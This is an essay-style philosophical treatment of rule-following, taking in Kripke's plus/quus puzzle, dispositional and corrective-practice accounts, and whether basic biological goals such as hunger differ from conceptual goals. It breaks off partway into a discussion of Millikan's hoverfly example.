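# Do goals that involve concepts presuppose rule-following, as basic biological goals do not?

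## What goals, concepts and rules are

Philosophers of language and mind use the term "rule-following" for cases in which a person acts on a general standard and gets things right or wrong by it, as when someone adds two numbers, continues a series or calls a thing a table. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the modern problem of rule-following in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) revived it. The main question is what makes it true that a person follows one rule and not another. A further question is whether a creature needs rules to pursue any goal at all, or only to pursue certain goals.

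Some philosophers explain rule-following in terms of a corrective practice, which is a settled habit, in one person or a group, of treating some responses as mistakes and revising them. But a person who corrects a mistake is trying to get something right, and so already has a goal. If having this goal requires following a rule, the explanation is circular. If some goals don't require following a rule, the explanation might start from those, provided that someone could correct mistakes in pursuit of them.

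### A hungry animal and a tomato

A hungry animal eats grubs and leaves pebbles. It seeks food because it is the kind of living thing that has to eat, and we can say this without supposing that it has any idea of food. A person who wants to eat a tomato may also be hungry, and bread could relieve her hunger, but only a tomato will give her what she wants. To get one, she has to tell it apart from other things. If she mistakes a persimmon for a tomato and eats it, she has fed herself but has not achieved her goal.

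The animal and the person both have goals, which are ends that a creature pursues. The animal's is a basic biological goal, an end an organism has by being the kind of living thing it is, whether or not it can classify anything as meeting that end. Theories of biological function, which explain what traits are for, address why living things have ends at all. The person's is a conceptual goal, which she can pursue only by classifying situations under a concept. Giving the right sum is a purer conceptual goal, since nothing in a human body needs sums.

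The animal does tell grubs from pebbles. This is discrimination: responding in one way to things of one sort and in another way to the rest. A coin-sorting machine discriminates too, and discriminating does not imply that the machine or the animal has a standard for what it does. A concept is a general way of classifying things that someone can apply correctly or incorrectly, though what else having a concept requires is disputed. Swallowing a pebble is bad for the animal, but the fact that it usually discriminates does not settle whether it has misclassified the pebble or merely swallowed it.

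### Conforming to a rule and following it

In this debate, "rule" covers much more than the sentences in a rulebook. In *Rule‐Following I*, a survey of the subject, Reiland (2023) counts as a rule anything general that can guide an agent and that actions can accord or fail to accord with. The function "add 2" is a rule when someone uses it to continue a series, and so is the property of being red when someone uses it to sort marbles into two piles. Unlike the rules of a legal code, neither contains a "must" or a "may".

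A pupil continuing the series 2, 4, 6, 8 who writes 1002 after 1000 has conformed to the rule "add 2". Conformity is acting in accord with a rule, whether or not the rule plays any part in producing the act. A child who hits the right keys by luck also conforms, as does one who copies the numbers from a neighbour without knowing what they are. Guidance is the part that an agent's grasp of a rule plays in producing and explaining what the agent does. A tired pupil who tries to add 2 but writes 1003 after 1000 is guided by her grasp of the rule but doesn't conform to it. On Reiland's definition, following a rule requires both conforming to it and being guided by one's grasp of it.

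The same behaviour can conform to many different rules, as an example of Wittgenstein's shows. A pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2 and makes no mistakes up to 1000. Then she writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that she is going on in the same way as before. Her first five hundred numbers conformed to "add 2", but also to "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", and to many other rules that give different numbers later. So we cannot tell from her behaviour up to 1000 which of these rules she was following, or whether she was following any. More examples would not help the teacher, because a longer list also fits many rules. Explaining the rule in words would not settle the matter either, since the pupil may interpret the words differently, and the same could happen with any explanation of those words.

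Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it, and he connected this with training and an established custom of following the rule. He also held that thinking one is following a rule differs from following it, since otherwise whatever seemed right to the pupil would be right. Commentators disagree about whether this rules out a solitary rule-follower. The distinction itself is easier to accept, and it explains much of the appeal of corrective practices, because people who can be mistaken about a rule need some way for the mistake to show.

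In everyday examples, people follow rules by trying to. Reiland points out that trying to add 2 is a state of mind that is already about adding 2. If all guidance were of this kind, rule-following would presuppose such thoughts and so could not explain how thoughts come to be about anything. Wilfrid Sellars and his followers therefore allow guidance without trying, as a sensitivity to what the rule requires. Others require more of guidance than Reiland does. In *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*, an essay on Kripke's legacy, Boghossian holds that a person who follows a rule has accepted it, and that this acceptance determines whether the act was correct, explains why the person did it, and justifies doing it. The woman in the kitchen does not normally consult a standard for tomatoes before she reaches for one, so on a demanding view of guidance she may count as following no rule, while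 on Sellars's view she may well be following one.

### Correct, and what one ought to do

Philosophers call rules, meanings and concepts "normative" because they involve correctness. In the weak sense, the word means only that some responses are correct and others incorrect, while in the strong sense it means that the agent ought to give the correct ones.

Hardly anyone denies weak normativity in the case of words. As Boghossian (1989) put it in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, if "green" means green, the word applies correctly to green things and not to others. The dispute is over whether an "ought" follows from this. His later essay gives a good reason to doubt that it does. Someone who means addition by "+" speaks correctly if she says that 68 + 57 is 125. But if she wants to mislead her audience, she ought to say something else, even though 125 is still the correct answer. What is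 correct can also differ from what one ought to believe. A false belief is incorrect even when the evidence is misleading and the thinker ought, given that evidence, to hold it. Boghossian is still willing to call correctness normative because it involves a standard, but he denies that an "ought" follows from it.

*The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a reply from defenders of the strong sense and the objections to it. Daniel Whiting argues that the liar does have an obligation to apply her words correctly, but that other considerations outweigh it. Anandi Hattiangadi answers that such an obligation should survive a mere lack of interest in fulfilling it, and she thinks none remains if neither the speaker nor her audience cares about the truth. Whiting maintains that there would still be a violation, though a trivial one. He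 has also proposed a weaker principle on which speakers may apply "green" to green things and to nothing else. The dispute is unresolved, so it would be unwise to rest a claim about goals on the strong sense.

There is a humbler kind of "ought" that everyone accepts. If you want to make the hut habitable, you ought to heat it. Likewise, if you want to eat a tomato, you ought to pick up the tomato and leave the persimmon. An "ought" of this kind comes from the goal together with the facts, and it lapses when the goal does. So it cannot be something that a person needs before she can have the goal. Anyone who argues that conceptual goals presuppose norms must have something else in mind, either the contested strong obligations or the weak point that a classification can be correct or incorrect. The weak version is the more promising of the two. (Allan Gibbard also speaks of a "weak" and a "strong"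 thesis about the normativity of meaning, but both of his theses concern "ought", so his weak thesis already asserts what the weak sense here leaves out.)

### Plus and quus

Even weak correctness is hard to account for, and Kripke's best-known example shows why. Imagine a person who has done many additions, all with numbers below 57. She now meets 68 + 57 for the first time, works it out and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He is not disputing the arithmetic. He suggests that in all her earlier calculations she used "plus" and "+" for a different function, quus, which Kripke defines like this:

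x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All the answers she has given to sums so far fit both addition and quus. For example, she answered 22 to 12 + 10, and both functions give 22. But 68 quus 57 is 5, so if she meant quus all along and wants to keep using the word as she did before, she should answer 5. The choice of 57 is arbitrary, because for any person there are numbers larger than any they have added, and the sceptic can define quus to differ from addition at those numbers.

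*Kripke's Wittgenstein*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two ways in which the answer 125 can be correct. It is correct as arithmetic because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is correct as a use of language only if this person means addition by "+", and this is what the sceptic questions. He grants her perfect recall of everything she has done and full access to everything that has gone on in her mind. Kripke agrees that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and the sceptic asks which fact that is. The fact must establish that she meant plus rather than quus, and it must also show why she is justified in answering 125.

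She might say that she once gave herself instructions: count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic will reply that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which differs from counting in the same cases where quus differs from plus. She might say that addition is the simpler function. Simplicity may help an observer choose between two guesses about what she meant, but it cannot be what makes it true that she meant plus. Even if she had a special feeling of meaning plus, she could not work out from it what to do with new numbers. Many philosophers have preferred a dispositional account, on which a person's inclinations to respond fix which rule they follow. Kripke objected to that too, partly because people are inclined to make mistakes.

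Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. Kripke found this result intolerable, and on Wittgenstein's behalf he suggested that we could live with it by letting other people say that she means plus as long as her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Even someone who rejects this remedy, or the sceptic's conclusion, can use the example to test any theory of what it is to follow a rule or have a concept. The theory has to explain why the person has this rule or concept and not a deviant one that also fits all her past behaviour.

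### From words to desires

The puzzle also arises for words that have nothing to do with numbers. Kripke invents the word "tabair", which means a table anywhere except at the foot of the Eiffel Tower, where it means a chair. If a speaker has never talked about furniture there, their past uses of "table" fit both meanings.

It is also hard to confine the puzzle to words. If we say that a speaker means tables because she intended her word for tables, the sceptic can ask what makes that intention about tables. Boghossian argued in his 1989 paper that a successful attack on the meaning of words must also reach the content of thoughts, whether words get their meaning from thoughts or thoughts get their content from words. *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds a third view, on which meaning and content depend on each other, and draws the same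 conclusion.

Desires and intentions are relevant here because things can accord with them or fail to, much as an answer accords with a rule. If a man intends to see a play on Wednesday, going to the theatre accords with his intention and staying at home to mark exams does not. If he desires one brand of cigar, smoking another will not satisfy that desire. Now suppose that the woman in the kitchen, who wants a tomato, has never been to Lisbon, and call something a "tomapper" if it is a tomato outside Lisbon or a red pepper in Lisbon. Everything she has ever reached for, enjoyed or pushed aside fits a desire for tomappers as well as it fits a desire for tomatoes. Something must make hers a desire for tomatoes rather than tomappers. Whether the sceptic can raise the same problem for the hungry animal depends on whether the animal's nature fixes its goal independently of how it classifies things.

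Reiland (2024), in *Rule‐Following II*, raises a serious objection to carrying the whole puzzle over from words to minds. He argues that people speak intentionally, so we can fairly demand that what a speaker means should guide her and justify what she says. Not all mental representation can be like that, because acting intentionally already requires a mind that represents things. Reiland accepts that one can still ask what makes a thought about tables and not tabairs, but he regards this question as analogous to the one about rule-following, not a case of it. He notes that Boghossian has since changed his mind. If Reiland is right, something must fix what the woman's desire is for, but it need not be a rule that she follows. His argument is about representation in general, though, so conscious, conceptual thought, such as working out whether the thing on the counter is a tomato, may still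 need guidance.

Two claims are therefore in question. The first is that basic biological goals need no rules, since an animal can seek food without following any rule about what food is. The second is that conceptual goals do need rules. This would follow if concepts were rules that agents follow in their cognitive activities, as Hommen (2023) maintains in *Seizing the World*. Part of the second claim follows almost directly from Reiland's broad definition, on which any property that someone uses as a principle for sorting is a rule. The harder question is whether a person can want a tomato, and go and get one, without being guided in her choice by a grasp of what counts as a tomato.

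## Whether correction presupposes the rules it is meant to explain

An explanation of rule-following that does not presuppose it could reasonably start from dispositions, because a thing can have a disposition without grasping anything. Glass is disposed to break, for example, and sugar to dissolve. On the simplest dispositional account, Jones means addition by "+" because she is disposed to answer "x + y = ?" with the sum. Kripke raised three objections to such accounts, and corrective practices matter here mainly because they might answer one of them, the objection from error.

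### Three objections to dispositional accounts

The objection from finitude is that Jones has no disposition to give the sums of most numbers, because they are too long for someone with a finite brain and a finite life to take in. The sceptic can therefore redefine quus so that it agrees with plus for every pair of numbers Jones could handle and gives 5 for every other pair. All her dispositions then fit both functions, just as all her past answers did.

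Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never come about. A glass on a kitchen shelf would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay on the way there. Similarly, Jones may be disposed to give sums that she will never be able to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Boghossian thinks the comparison fails. We can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine Jones adding the enormous numbers, we have to give her something like a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, yet nobody concludes from this that she has the ability to be world champion.

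The objection from error concerns people who go wrong regularly. Suppose Smith never carries when he adds. To work out 19 + 19, he adds the nines, writes down the 8, drops the 1 and answers 28. We want to say he made a mistake in addition. But if his dispositions settle what he means by "plus", he means a function that gives 28 for these numbers, and his answer is correct.

Handfield and Bird (2007), in *Dispositions, rules, and finks*, reject the suggestion that Smith has the disposition to add but something else interferes with it, much as packing material stops a fragile vase from breaking when dropped. They argue that this explanation does not work for people, because at least some of what interferes is fairly permanent and belongs to the person's own make-up. If forgetting to carry is as much a part of Smith as anything else in how he handles numbers, it is hard to see why one of his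 dispositions should count as the real one and the other as interference.

The objection from normativity is that a disposition concerns what Jones would answer, whereas what she means bears on what she should answer. If this "should" is normative in the strong sense, the objection relies on an obligation that is disputed. If it is normative only in the weak sense, a dispositional account could meet the objection by distinguishing Smith's correct answers from his mistakes for all numbers. Some readers of Kripke also require that meaning addition should guide Jones and justify her answer, and a bare disposition does not obviously do either.

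### Adding dispositions to correct

Smith has other dispositions besides the one that makes him write 28. Suppose he pushes together two heaps of 19 nuts, counts them and gets 38. If he keeps both answers, nothing in his behaviour shows that 28 is a mistake. But he may take the clash as a sign that something has gone wrong, go back over his working, find the 1 that he dropped and write 38 from then on. Then we have some reason to say that 28 was a mistake by his own standard. The repair to the dispositional account is to let such dispositions to notice clashes and look for their causes help determine which rule he follows.

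Philip Pettit has defended such an account since *The Reality of Rule-Following* (1990, reprinted 2014). A person who has seen a few examples of something is inclined to treat certain further cases in the same way. Her inclination picks out a property for her, but it does not settle which things have that property. *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (Pettit 2023) uses this idea to describe how rule-following could begin. Two people who disagree about a case assume that they are after the same property and that some hindrance, such as distance or colour-blindness, has affected one of them. If they can't find one, they may check which judgement most other people share, and whoever is out of step normally gives way. A person follows the rule when she responds as she would with nothing hindering her, so she can be wrong about what it requires even when she feels sure.

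Pettit's account relies heavily on the idea of a hindrance, which he identifies by its role as whatever best explains the clash, given that both parties are tracking the same property. Hindriks (2004), in *A Modest Solution to the Problem of Rule-Following*, instead states the normal conditions explicitly. For colours, these might be daylight and ordinary eyesight. He offers his theory only for response-dependent concepts, whose application depends on how things strike people. An explicit list of conditions is easier to check for hidden circularity than Pettit's formula, but it is hard to imagine such a list for "game" or "tool".

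Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could do this alone. Opponents of solitary rule-following hold that someone isolated from birth could never become aware of a standard that her actions might fail to meet. Jussi Haukioja (2005) argued that she could follow rules, after examining three possible cases of solitary corrective practice. Pettit allows that a person might notice that her responses vary over time, identify what was obstructing some of them, and try to track whatever shows up without the obstruction. He thinks this is possible in principle but unlikely. Huemer (2020), in *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, holds that only social creatures can follow rules, since they have to keep adjusting their behaviour to that of others in the group.

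Other people certainly make it more likely that mistakes are noticed. If Smith always fails to carry the 1 when he adds, and never counts his nuts, his answers agree with one another and nothing prompts him to correct them. A neighbour who carries would disagree with him at once. But neither two people nor a whole village will ever disagree about numbers that none of them can take in. So corrective dispositions, whether in one person or many, may answer the objection from error, but they don't answer the objection from finitude.

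### The charge of circularity

Pettit reports Alexander Miller's suggestion that Pettit's own explanation may be circular, because it presupposes the rule-following it is meant to explain. Blackburn said that Jones's answer for an enormous number is the one she would reach by repeating procedures she is disposed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to this view, that using a procedure is already following a rule.

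In the case of correction, an argument about goals makes the charge more precise:

1. A change of response is a correction only relative to a goal that the first response failed to meet.
2. That goal is either a basic biological goal or a conceptual goal.
3. Basic biological goals are too coarse to fix the boundary of a concept.
4. Conceptual goals already depend on a rule.
5. So correction cannot explain rule-following from scratch.

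Corrections that serve a basic biological goal do not determine which concept a person is applying or, therefore, which rule she is following. If the goal involves concepts, she had a rule before she made the correction.

Only the argument's conclusion resembles Miller's charge, which he directed at Pettit's account, not at every appeal to correction. The earlier steps are a reconstruction. Pettit comes close to asserting step 1 when he says that people defer to the majority to track a property, not merely to get along. Hommen's view that concepts are rules would support step 4. The division of goals into two kinds and the claim that basic goals are too coarse have no similar support, and they need the closest scrutiny.

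### A pepper and two stores of food

Suppose the woman in the kitchen reaches for a tomato in bad light but picks up a red pepper and eats it. As with the persimmon, she has fed herself, so a creature whose only goal was to relieve its hunger would have no reason to act differently next time.

Pettit uses the same mix-up to illustrate how people keep their habits under control. Biting into the pepper, he says, would raise a red flag and make us look more carefully at what we put in our mouths. It surely would, but the flag comes from the unexpected taste and has nothing to do with hunger. An animal with only basic goals and no idea of a tomato could be surprised in this way. But the surprise alone wouldn't reveal a misclassification, because classifying things by flavour is different from classifying them as tomatoes. A watery winter tomato might surprise her as much as the pepper did, and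 a different fruit with the right taste would not surprise her at all. She could also conclude from the surprise that tomatoes sometimes taste like this. To conclude instead that she mistook a pepper for a tomato, she must already be trying to distinguish the two.

A basic goal can sometimes favour plus over quus. A forager has 68 dried fish in one store and 57 in another, and her household eats one a day. She adds by quus and concludes that she has food for 5 days. She goes out across the ice for more and gets frostbite. If she had used plus, she would have known that she had food for 125 days and stayed at home. Her need to stay alive and uninjured favours plus here, so step 3 is false if it means that basic goals never favour one way of calculating over another.

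But her injury shows only that quus is a bad way to reckon up stores. It doesn't show that she misapplied her own rule, because 5 is the correct answer if that rule was quus. If she answers 125 next time, she may have corrected a mistake in addition or replaced one rule with a better one, and her frostbite is compatible with either. The answer 125 also fits any number of functions that differ from plus for larger numbers. Suppose that quus differs from plus only above a number greater than any quantity on which someone's survival could depend. Then no forager will ever freeze through adding by quus. A living thing's needs and dispositions are both finite, so beyond about the same point neither can settle which function it is using.

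Someone could accept this and reply that the forager's rule has no answer for numbers that can never matter to her, because a boundary that no one will reach in a lifetime does not need to be settled. This would be reasonable for a creature that uses numbers only to count fish. It is much less plausible for people who do arithmetic, since they assume that any two numbers have a sum, whether or not anyone could write it down, and that "+" stands for the function that gives it.

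### Convergence without a goal

Responses can converge without anyone aiming at convergence. Two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can fall into step, and so can two people walking together. People who move to a new town pick up its accent without trying. Huemer describes a natural human inclination of this sort to fine-tune one's behaviour to that of others in a shared practice. If a clash simply set off adjustments until it disappeared, the process would not require anyone to have a goal.

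But nobody would have corrected anything either. Neither clock was wrong before the two fell into step, and an accent can drift one way and then back without anyone making a mistake. These cases therefore support step 1. They also suggest that one could start from mere convergence, which needs no rule, and treat correction as a later development. One would then have to explain how people went from adjusting their responses to correcting them.

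Cells are a harder case for step 1. When a cell copies its DNA, enzymes replace most of the mismatched bases with the right ones, which biologists call error correction. The enzymes have no goals, but the copy is still faulty relative to what the copying is for. So step 1 is false unless "goal" also covers biological functions. Broadening the word this way does little harm, but functions might then supply the standard. Whether they set a more exact standard than hunger does depends on how one explains what a trait is for.

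### Goals of a third kind

Step 2 is false if we take the two definitions as they stand. Pettit mentions a pigeon conditioned to peck for food at triangular doors. The pigeon does not have the goal of finding triangular doors just by being a pigeon, and it does not need a concept of a triangle if it can find the doors by discrimination alone. Its goal is acquired, and is neither basic nor conceptual. The goal is also much more specific than hunger, since a square door would not satisfy it.

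A defender of the argument can restate the step to cover all goals by dividing them into those a creature can pursue by discrimination alone and those that require a concept. The claim about coarseness then has to hold for everything that creatures pursue by discrimination, and the example of hunger cannot establish that. The best argument for this wider claim is again the objection from error. Something has to make a door the right kind of door for the pigeon. If it is the food behind the door, the pigeon's goal is only eating. If a door is right whenever the pigeon is inclined to peck at it, the pigeon cannot peck at a wrong one. Pettit agrees that such training is not enough for rule-following, because it lets the pigeon respond to triangular doors without making triangularity something it could try to track.

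Agreement with other people is another candidate for a third kind of goal. Someone who wants only to call things what her neighbours call them has a goal as fine-grained as her neighbours' responses. She can fail to achieve it, but the group as a whole cannot fail. If everybody takes the pepper for a tomato, she achieves her goal by making the same mistake. The people in Pettit's story instead defer to the majority to find out whether the thing really has the property, and that looks like a conceptual goal.

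If trying to track a common property is a conceptual goal, Pettit's account faces step 4, the claim that conceptual goals already depend on a rule. Pettit replies that people need not have any thought about a common property. They may assume that there is one only in the sense that they are disposed to act as they would if there were. Whether his account is circular depends on whether such a disposition is enough for trying to track a property. If it is, a creature could have at least one conceptual goal without first grasping a rule, and step 4 would be too strong. If it is not, his people are only adjusting to one another, in a more complicated way than the clocks.

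### A dispositional account that does without correction

Jared Warren's 2020 account does not use correction, so an argument about the goals of correction does not apply to it. He answers the objection from error by considering only how people respond when their minds are working normally. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, Jones means addition if she has a stable disposition to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal when nothing interferes with her general cognitive functioning, so she isn't drunk, exhausted, badly hungover or breathing mind-altering chemicals. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of answers other than the sum to answers that give the sum tends towards zero as she faces more questions. These conditions do not mention meaning or rules, and Warren holds that answering the objection from finitude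 depends on getting this part of the account right.

The encyclopedia's objection is that this disposition could belong either to someone who means addition and answers correctly or to someone who means a function like quus and, by that standard, keeps getting the answer wrong. To exclude the second person, Warren would have to describe normal situations in a way that rules out all of the infinitely many deviant functions the person might mean. The objectors see no way to do this except by adding that the person means addition, which would bring back what the account was supposed to explain.

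Warren could reply that his theory rules out the second person, since it implies that anyone with this disposition means addition. The objection will then persuade only those who already think that what a person means can differ from what she is disposed to say with a clear head. Smith's case gives them a better reason to think so. He may be sober and well rested every time he drops the 1, and his wrong answers will not become less frequent as the questions go on. By Warren's standard he does not mean addition, though most of us would say that he means it and is bad at it. We are inclined to say this because he would accept 38 if he counted the nuts, so a defender of Warren may have to appeal to Smith's dispositions to correct his answers after all.

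### When a circle is a fault

An explanation of how someone follows a rule can presuppose other rules without being circular. If we explain Smith's grasp of addition by his wish to match the count of the nuts, we presuppose that he can count, but not that he can add. If we explain how a child comes to follow a rule by describing the adults who correct her, we presuppose that the adults have rules. Each explanation accounts for one rule, or one person's rules, by appeal to others, and each may well be true. Such an explanation becomes circular only when it is meant to account for all rule-following at once.

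That circle defeats a reductive account, which has to explain what following a rule consists in without using the notions of rule, meaning or understanding. If following a rule consists in correcting one's mistakes, and making a mistake means breaking a rule, the explanation uses the notion of a rule. Kripke's sceptic could also repeat his challenge when Smith checks his sum by counting, and ask what made it counting and not quounting.

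John McDowell and Barry Stroud think the reductive aim is itself the error. McDowell reads Wittgenstein as showing that the paradox rests on the mistaken assumption that a person can grasp a rule only by interpreting it, rather than as solving the paradox. Without that assumption, we can say that Jones means addition and that 125 accords with what she means, and no further explanation is needed. Stroud calls the paradox the expression of "an unsatisfiable demand". The sceptic wants facts that a person could recognise before she understood any language, together with rules that would tell her what it was correct to say, given those facts. But she could not learn her first language this way, because she would already have to understand the rules. Stroud concludes that we cannot explain meaning from outside it, and that this is no defect in our understanding of it.

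The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even if nobody needs facts that instruct her, we can still ask the simpler question of what makes a certain answer correct, given what Jones means. McDowell might reply that this question comes from the same confusion. That would be fair if every possible answer were reductive, but Claudine Verheggen argues that some are not. We can give up on reducing meaning to something else and still find out what it requires. In her view, it requires awareness that one may be mistaken, which a person can get only by talking with someone else about things in the world they share. If she is right, rule-following could require correction without consisting in it.

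How much the circularity matters to Pettit depends on which of these aims he has. The encyclopedia classes his 1990 account as a form of non-reductionism, on which at least some rules require dealings with other people. Such an account could mention rules when describing how people correct one another and still be informative. By 2023 he wanted to explain the capacity to follow rules in terms a naturalist would accept, starting from creatures that did not yet have it, and circularity would undermine that explanation. McDowell and Stroud can decline to say what meaning consists in, but they do not deny that human beings had ancestors who followed no rules. An explanation of how rule-following began cannot start with a creature that is already trying to get a rule right.

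## Goals an organism has by nature

To explain how rule-following began, a naturalist needs creatures that have goals they don't need to grasp. A root growing towards water seems to have a goal of this kind. But a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl also ends up in the same place each time, and nobody thinks it is trying to get there. An account of basic biological goals has to explain what distinguishes the root from the marble, without supposing that the root represents water.

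### Past selection and present upkeep

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander have defended the selected-effect account, on which a trait's purpose is whatever its earlier instances did that led natural selection to keep it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped the ancestors of today's animals survive, so hearts are for pumping. A heart too diseased to pump still has that purpose, because the purpose comes from the history of hearts rather than from what that heart can do.

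The self-maintenance account explains an organism's natural goals by how it keeps itself going now. Living things, unlike marbles, stay in existence only by constantly using energy to rebuild themselves. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama defend a version on which the heart is for pumping because the rest of the body relies on its pumping to keep going, and the heart relies on the rest of the body in turn. The resulting standard for how the body should work can be quite detailed. For example, the body needs its blood at a certain rate, and someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than usual.

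The accounts disagree about some cases. If lightning happened to assemble an exact copy of a living fox, the copy's heart would keep it alive but, having no history, would have no function on the selected-effect account. Conversely, many salmon die soon after spawning, so spawning does nothing to maintain them, though selection has plainly favoured it. The accounts mostly agree about hunger, since getting nourishment explains why hunger evolved and also keeps the animal alive now. But they can differ about particular appetites, such as a craving for sugar. The craving probably helped people who seldom found sugar, and on the selected-effect account it still performs its function in a diabetic whom it harms. Neither account makes a trait's function depend on what the organism thinks.

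Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that functions belong to traits and goals to whole organisms, and that we can infer an organism's goals from the functions of its traits only if those traits work towards the same end. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps its jaws to the tip, where a sheep may swallow it. The fluke needs to be swallowed to complete its life cycle. The climb serves the fluke's reproduction at the expense of the ant's, so it would be a mistake to attribute the climb to a goal of the ant. Hunger is different, because feeding supports nearly everything else an animal does.

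### Pursuing an end

A heart has a function but does not pursue goals. Barandiaran and Rama explain pursuit by comparing behaviour to a ball rolling over a landscape. The hollows where the ball tends to settle are called attractors, and a goal is a temporary attractor in the animal's behaviour, which nothing in the animal has to encode. The animal's own movements keep changing the shape of the landscape, and reaching a goal removes the hollow.

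They recognise that this can't be the whole explanation. If every state in which behaviour settled were a goal, no animal could ever fail to reach its goal, and since all animals end up dead, their chief goal would be to die. They therefore add three requirements. First, the behaviour has to begin under the influence of the goal. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note was not walking down the street to find it, although she does bend down to pick it up. Second, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch methods while the behaviour is under way. Third, success and failure must affect what the agent does next. After success it moves on to something else, and after failure it tries again, tries another way or gives up in favour of a related goal. A washing machine stuck in its cycle does none of this. A fox that digs at an empty burrow, tries the next one and then goes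 to look for beetles seems to meet all three requirements.

Goals also serve further goals. In Barandiaran and Rama's main example, a party guest wants ginger ale in a particular glass. She looks in the refrigerator and the pantry, then tries a shop and finally a café. Wanting ginger ale is a conceptual goal, but they apply the same requirements to it as to simpler ones. This suggests that an animal can meet the requirements without concepts. It also suggests that the requirements can't explain what makes a goal the goal it is, because the guest would have searched the same places in the same order if she had wanted anything that tasted like ginger ale.

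Barandiaran and Rama test the requirements on a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. Then the adult hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama think that the habit of reaching for A conflicts with the memory of the toy at B, and that the error is a failure to coordinate the two. Infants do adjust their course when someone moves the hiding place, and they look more at the people around them after a wrong search. The evidence is thinnest on the requirement about failure, because hardly any published studies record what infants do immediately after a wrong search, and only experimenters' informal reports suggest that some of them then try B.

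Even so, the infant has failed to get what it was after, and it did so without mistaking anything else for the toy. Basic biological goals seem to allow the same sort of failure. An animal that swallows a pebble has failed to feed itself, whether or not it took the pebble for food.

### Hunger and its markers

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, begin with what they call survival goals, such as getting enough nutrition, avoiding predators and keeping a stable body temperature. They hold that activities directed at these goals are normative, even without intention, consciousness or language, because they can come too early or too late, be too weak or too strong, or go in the wrong direction. They also distinguish behaving in a goal-directed way, which is the phenomenon to be explained, from having a goal, which is one possible explanation of it.

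Their most useful idea is the marker, a physical sign of the thing an organism needs to respond to. Blood should clot when there is an injury, but platelets, the cells that start clotting, cannot detect injuries as such. They respond to a short repeated sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that injuries expose. The same sequence can appear on a fatty deposit inside an artery, and then the platelets may form a clot that blocks the artery.

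Hunger also works through markers. Food takes hours to reach the tissues, so an animal that kept eating until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Mammals stop earlier, in response to hormones and the stretching of the stomach and intestine. If an animal filled its stomach with something indigestible, the stretching could make it stop eating before it had taken in any nutrients.

Because the marker and the need can come apart, hunger has a standard that does not depend on how the animal is inclined to respond. Something can be the wrong thing to eat even if every member of the species is inclined to eat it. The pigeon trained to peck at triangular doors may have no such standard. An organism may also change its response to a marker when things go badly. The roundworm *C. elegans* feeds on bacteria and finds them by smell, but some harmful bacteria smell like food. Hill and colleagues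 cite an experiment in which worms that were at first drawn to such a smell learned to avoid it. The worms did better by their need for food and safety, and we need not suppose that they had any rule about bacteria. (Whether a hungry animal acts on an expectation of food or merely out of habit is a separate question, which experimenters have studied mostly in rats.)

### Reducing pain and avoiding it as pain

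Both accounts of function also apply to pain. An animal that rests an injured foot because it hurts protects itself from further damage. This protection helps explain why pain evolved, and it helps keep the animal alive.

"Avoiding pain" can mean two things, however. A dog with a thorn in its paw lifts the paw and licks it, and the pain eases. The dog reduces its pain, but it does not have to classify the state as pain to do so. A man who asks his dentist for an injection before the drilling starts feels no pain yet. He wants to avoid something he expects, because it would be pain. An injection that only stopped him from flinching would not give him what he wanted. To have this goal, he must be able to classify possible future states as pain or not pain. His goal is therefore conceptual, and only the dog's is clearly a basic biological one.

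Behaviour alone doesn't always show whether a creature's goal involves concepts. A dog that refuses to go into the vet's surgery may only be responding to a place it has learned to associate with being hurt, and discrimination is enough for that. A creature can also presumably feel pain as unpleasant without recognising it as pain, as a newborn baby does before it can tell its pains from its other feelings.

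Colin Klein and others hold that pain works as a command. On this view, the pain of a broken ankle is primarily an order, such as "Keep your weight off that ankle!", rather than a description of the ankle. The goal that pain sets is therefore to protect a part of the body, which is different from getting rid of the pain. Someone who takes a painkiller and walks on the ankle gets rid of the pain but disobeys the order.

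A person who obeys an order normally has to understand it. If the dog had to understand its pain in this way, even protecting a paw would require a grasp of something like a rule. A defender of the view that pain is a command can reply that the pain moves the dog to act without the dog having to interpret anything. Some responses must be like this, as the case of Wittgenstein's pupil showed. But the reply doesn't explain what gives the command its content. A dog that has never been to Lisbon would behave the same way whether the command was "Keep your weight off that foot" or "Keep your weight off that foot except in Lisbon", so something else has to make it the first command and not the second. The function of pain is an obvious candidate, and Millikan has argued that functions can determine content in this way.

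### Hoverflies and quoverflies

In *Grounding Normativity in Biology*, Pelland (2019) explains and defends Millikan's 1990 argument. When a male hoverfly detects something that looks like a female, he takes a course that will intercept her. We can describe this as conforming to the rule "Intercept females". But everything he and his ancestors have done also fits a "quoverfly" rule, under which males intercept females everywhere except in some valley no hoverfly has yet visited, where they fly the other way.

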